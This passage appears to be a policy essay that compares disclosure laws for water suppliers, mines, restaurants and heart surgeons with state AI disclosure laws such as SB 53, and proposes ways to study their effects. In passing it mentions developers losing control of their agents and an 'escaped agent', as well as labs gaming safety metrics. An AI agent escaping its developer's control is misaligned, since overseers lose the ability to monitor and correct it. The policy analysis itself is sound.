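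### Water bills and mine injuries

A 1996 amendment to the US Safe Drinking Water Act required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to every customer, while smaller ones could use less direct methods, such as printing it in a newspaper. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They estimated that the rule reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

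This is a large effect for a leaflet, especially since most customers can't switch to another water supplier. They can complain to local officials, though, and a manager who expects complaints has a reason to fix the problem first. The study's main weakness is that large and small suppliers differ in other ways, so the large ones might have been improving faster anyway.

Recorded violations can also fall without the water getting cleaner. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling Out*, found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples to avoid a bacteria violation. For many suppliers, a violation depended on the percentage of samples that tested positive in a month, so extra clean samples could bring that percentage back under the limit.

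Since 2010, companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their mines' safety records in those reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners do not file such reports. Both groups faced the same safety inspectors. After the change, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% in the mines covered by the rule, relative to the others. Output per hour also fell slightly, which suggests that the companies really did put more effort into safety.

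All the safety records were already on a government website, and the law only put them where investors would see them. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices and mutual funds' holdings changed in response to the information, so greater awareness among investors probably explains at least some of the improvement.

### Restaurants and heart surgery

For years, the restaurant grade card was the standard example of disclosure working. In 1998 Los Angeles County began having restaurants post in their windows the A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne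 illness by 20%.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the health result. A major salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so illness was likely to fall afterwards whatever restaurants did. They found the same drop in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The restaurants may still have become cleaner, but the 20% fall in admissions is not good evidence of that.

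Jin and Leslie had a comparison group, a large number of restaurants and a measure of actual illness, but one regional outbreak still misled them. The Hugging Face attack could similarly mislead a study of SB 53, since AI developers would probably have become more careful after it even without the law.

Even a measure tied closely to harm can create bad incentives. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see that a patient is riskier than the official data indicate, and can easily improve a score by refusing that patient.

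*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in the rest of the country. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier people. Hospital spending on their bypass patients in the year before surgery, a rough sign of how ill they were, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. Sicker patients had worse health outcomes, and the cost of care rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

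### Would the same thing work for AI?

Water suppliers and mines reported counts of violations or injuries, a simple measure that was close to the harm people cared about. A safety framework is a long description of a company's plans, which a reader has to interpret. A count of the times a developer lost control of its agents would be much closer to the mining measure. But OpenAI allegedly gave investigators one number and the public a much smaller one, so a law would have to define an incident precisely. A rate per million hours of agent activity would be fairer than a total, which would penalise a company for running more agents.

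Developers could still behave like the heart surgeons. A company that wanted a clean record could choose tests its model was likely to pass. It could also keep a risky model for internal use, since SB 53 keeps summaries of internal risks confidential and requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. Worst of all, it could monitor its agents less and so record fewer incidents. Publishing incident counts would therefore be safe only if the law also set a minimum level of monitoring.

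The successful laws put information in front of people who could act on it. Few chatbot users will read a system card, but investors and business customers are more likely to. The mining study suggests that including AI incident figures in companies' financial reports might have an effect even if the figures were already public. State officials can respond most directly, with fines or new rules, but if a developer reports to them confidentially, no one else can respond to the report.

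Someone also has to check the figures. Federal inspectors issue the citations in a mine's safety record, and county inspectors grade restaurants. Under SB 53, developers mostly report on themselves. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models for developers, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Newsom's panel suggested that the state could assign auditors instead, which would remove much of this pressure.

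Comparing companies is also difficult. A diner can choose a restaurant with an A over one with a C, but frontier developers use different scales for danger, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels. Nobody has established that a level on one scale matches a level on another. There are also so few developers that a reader can't easily tell what a normal result would be.

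The water and mining laws also had the advantage of publicising violations of existing rules. To get a better report, a water supplier had to meet a standard for clean water. SB 53 lets developers design their own frameworks, so even perfect compliance might leave their safeguards as weak as before. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would make AI disclosure more like the water example, depending on how strict they were.

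Frontier AI disclosure therefore lacks most of the features that seem to have made the water and mining laws work. It may still have some effect, but legislators shouldn't expect a 30% fall in dangerous incidents from a law that mostly leads companies to publish frameworks.

### A better study of AI laws

New York's RAISE Act and much of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. All three state laws apply to largely the same developers, so on each start date nearly every company worth studying becomes subject to the new rules. That leaves researchers without a good comparison group, which they could have if some companies became subject to a law later than others.

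California's revenue threshold is more promising, because a researcher could compare frontier developers just above $500 million a year with those just below it, which have much lighter duties. The problem is that there are few such companies. Suppose there were three on each side, and the researcher ranked all six by how much their safety testing had improved. There are 20 possible top threes, so even if the law had no effect, the covered companies would take all three places by chance one time in 20. That is the strongest result the ranking could give, and it only just meets the usual standard for statistical evidence. If the covered companies came first, second and fourth, a result at least that favourable to the law would occur by chance one time in ten.

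Companies just below the $500 million threshold may also make a poor comparison group, because a fast-growing start-up that expects to pass it next year has good reason to prepare for the law now. Chinese developers whose models fall below the computing threshold are another option, but they face different customers and a different government.

Researchers might do better to compare different promises made by the same company. From 2028, Illinois auditors will check whether developers have followed their frameworks on catastrophic risk, but they will not check most other promises, such as those about protecting children or deleting users' data. A researcher could record how often each developer kept each kind of promise before and after the audits began. If developers became more reliable only about catastrophic risk, the audits would be a likely reason, because events that made a company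 more careful in general, such as a change of leadership, should affect both kinds.

This would give the researcher hundreds of promises to study instead of six companies, but the promises wouldn't all be independent evidence, because one decision by a chief executive can change 50 of them on the same day. Many promises are also too vague to check from outside. A developer that hired more staff to prepare for the audit might also use them to keep its other promises, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

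A researcher would need to measure conduct directly, such as how many days outside testers had with a model before its release, how long the company took to notice an escaped agent, and whether it delayed a launch after a bad result. Someone would have to start collecting this data before the new duties begin. Much of it is private, so the study would need help from the developers or the officials who receive their reports. California's yearly summary will combine and anonymise the incidents, so a researcher could not use it to compare companies that a duty covers with those it does not.
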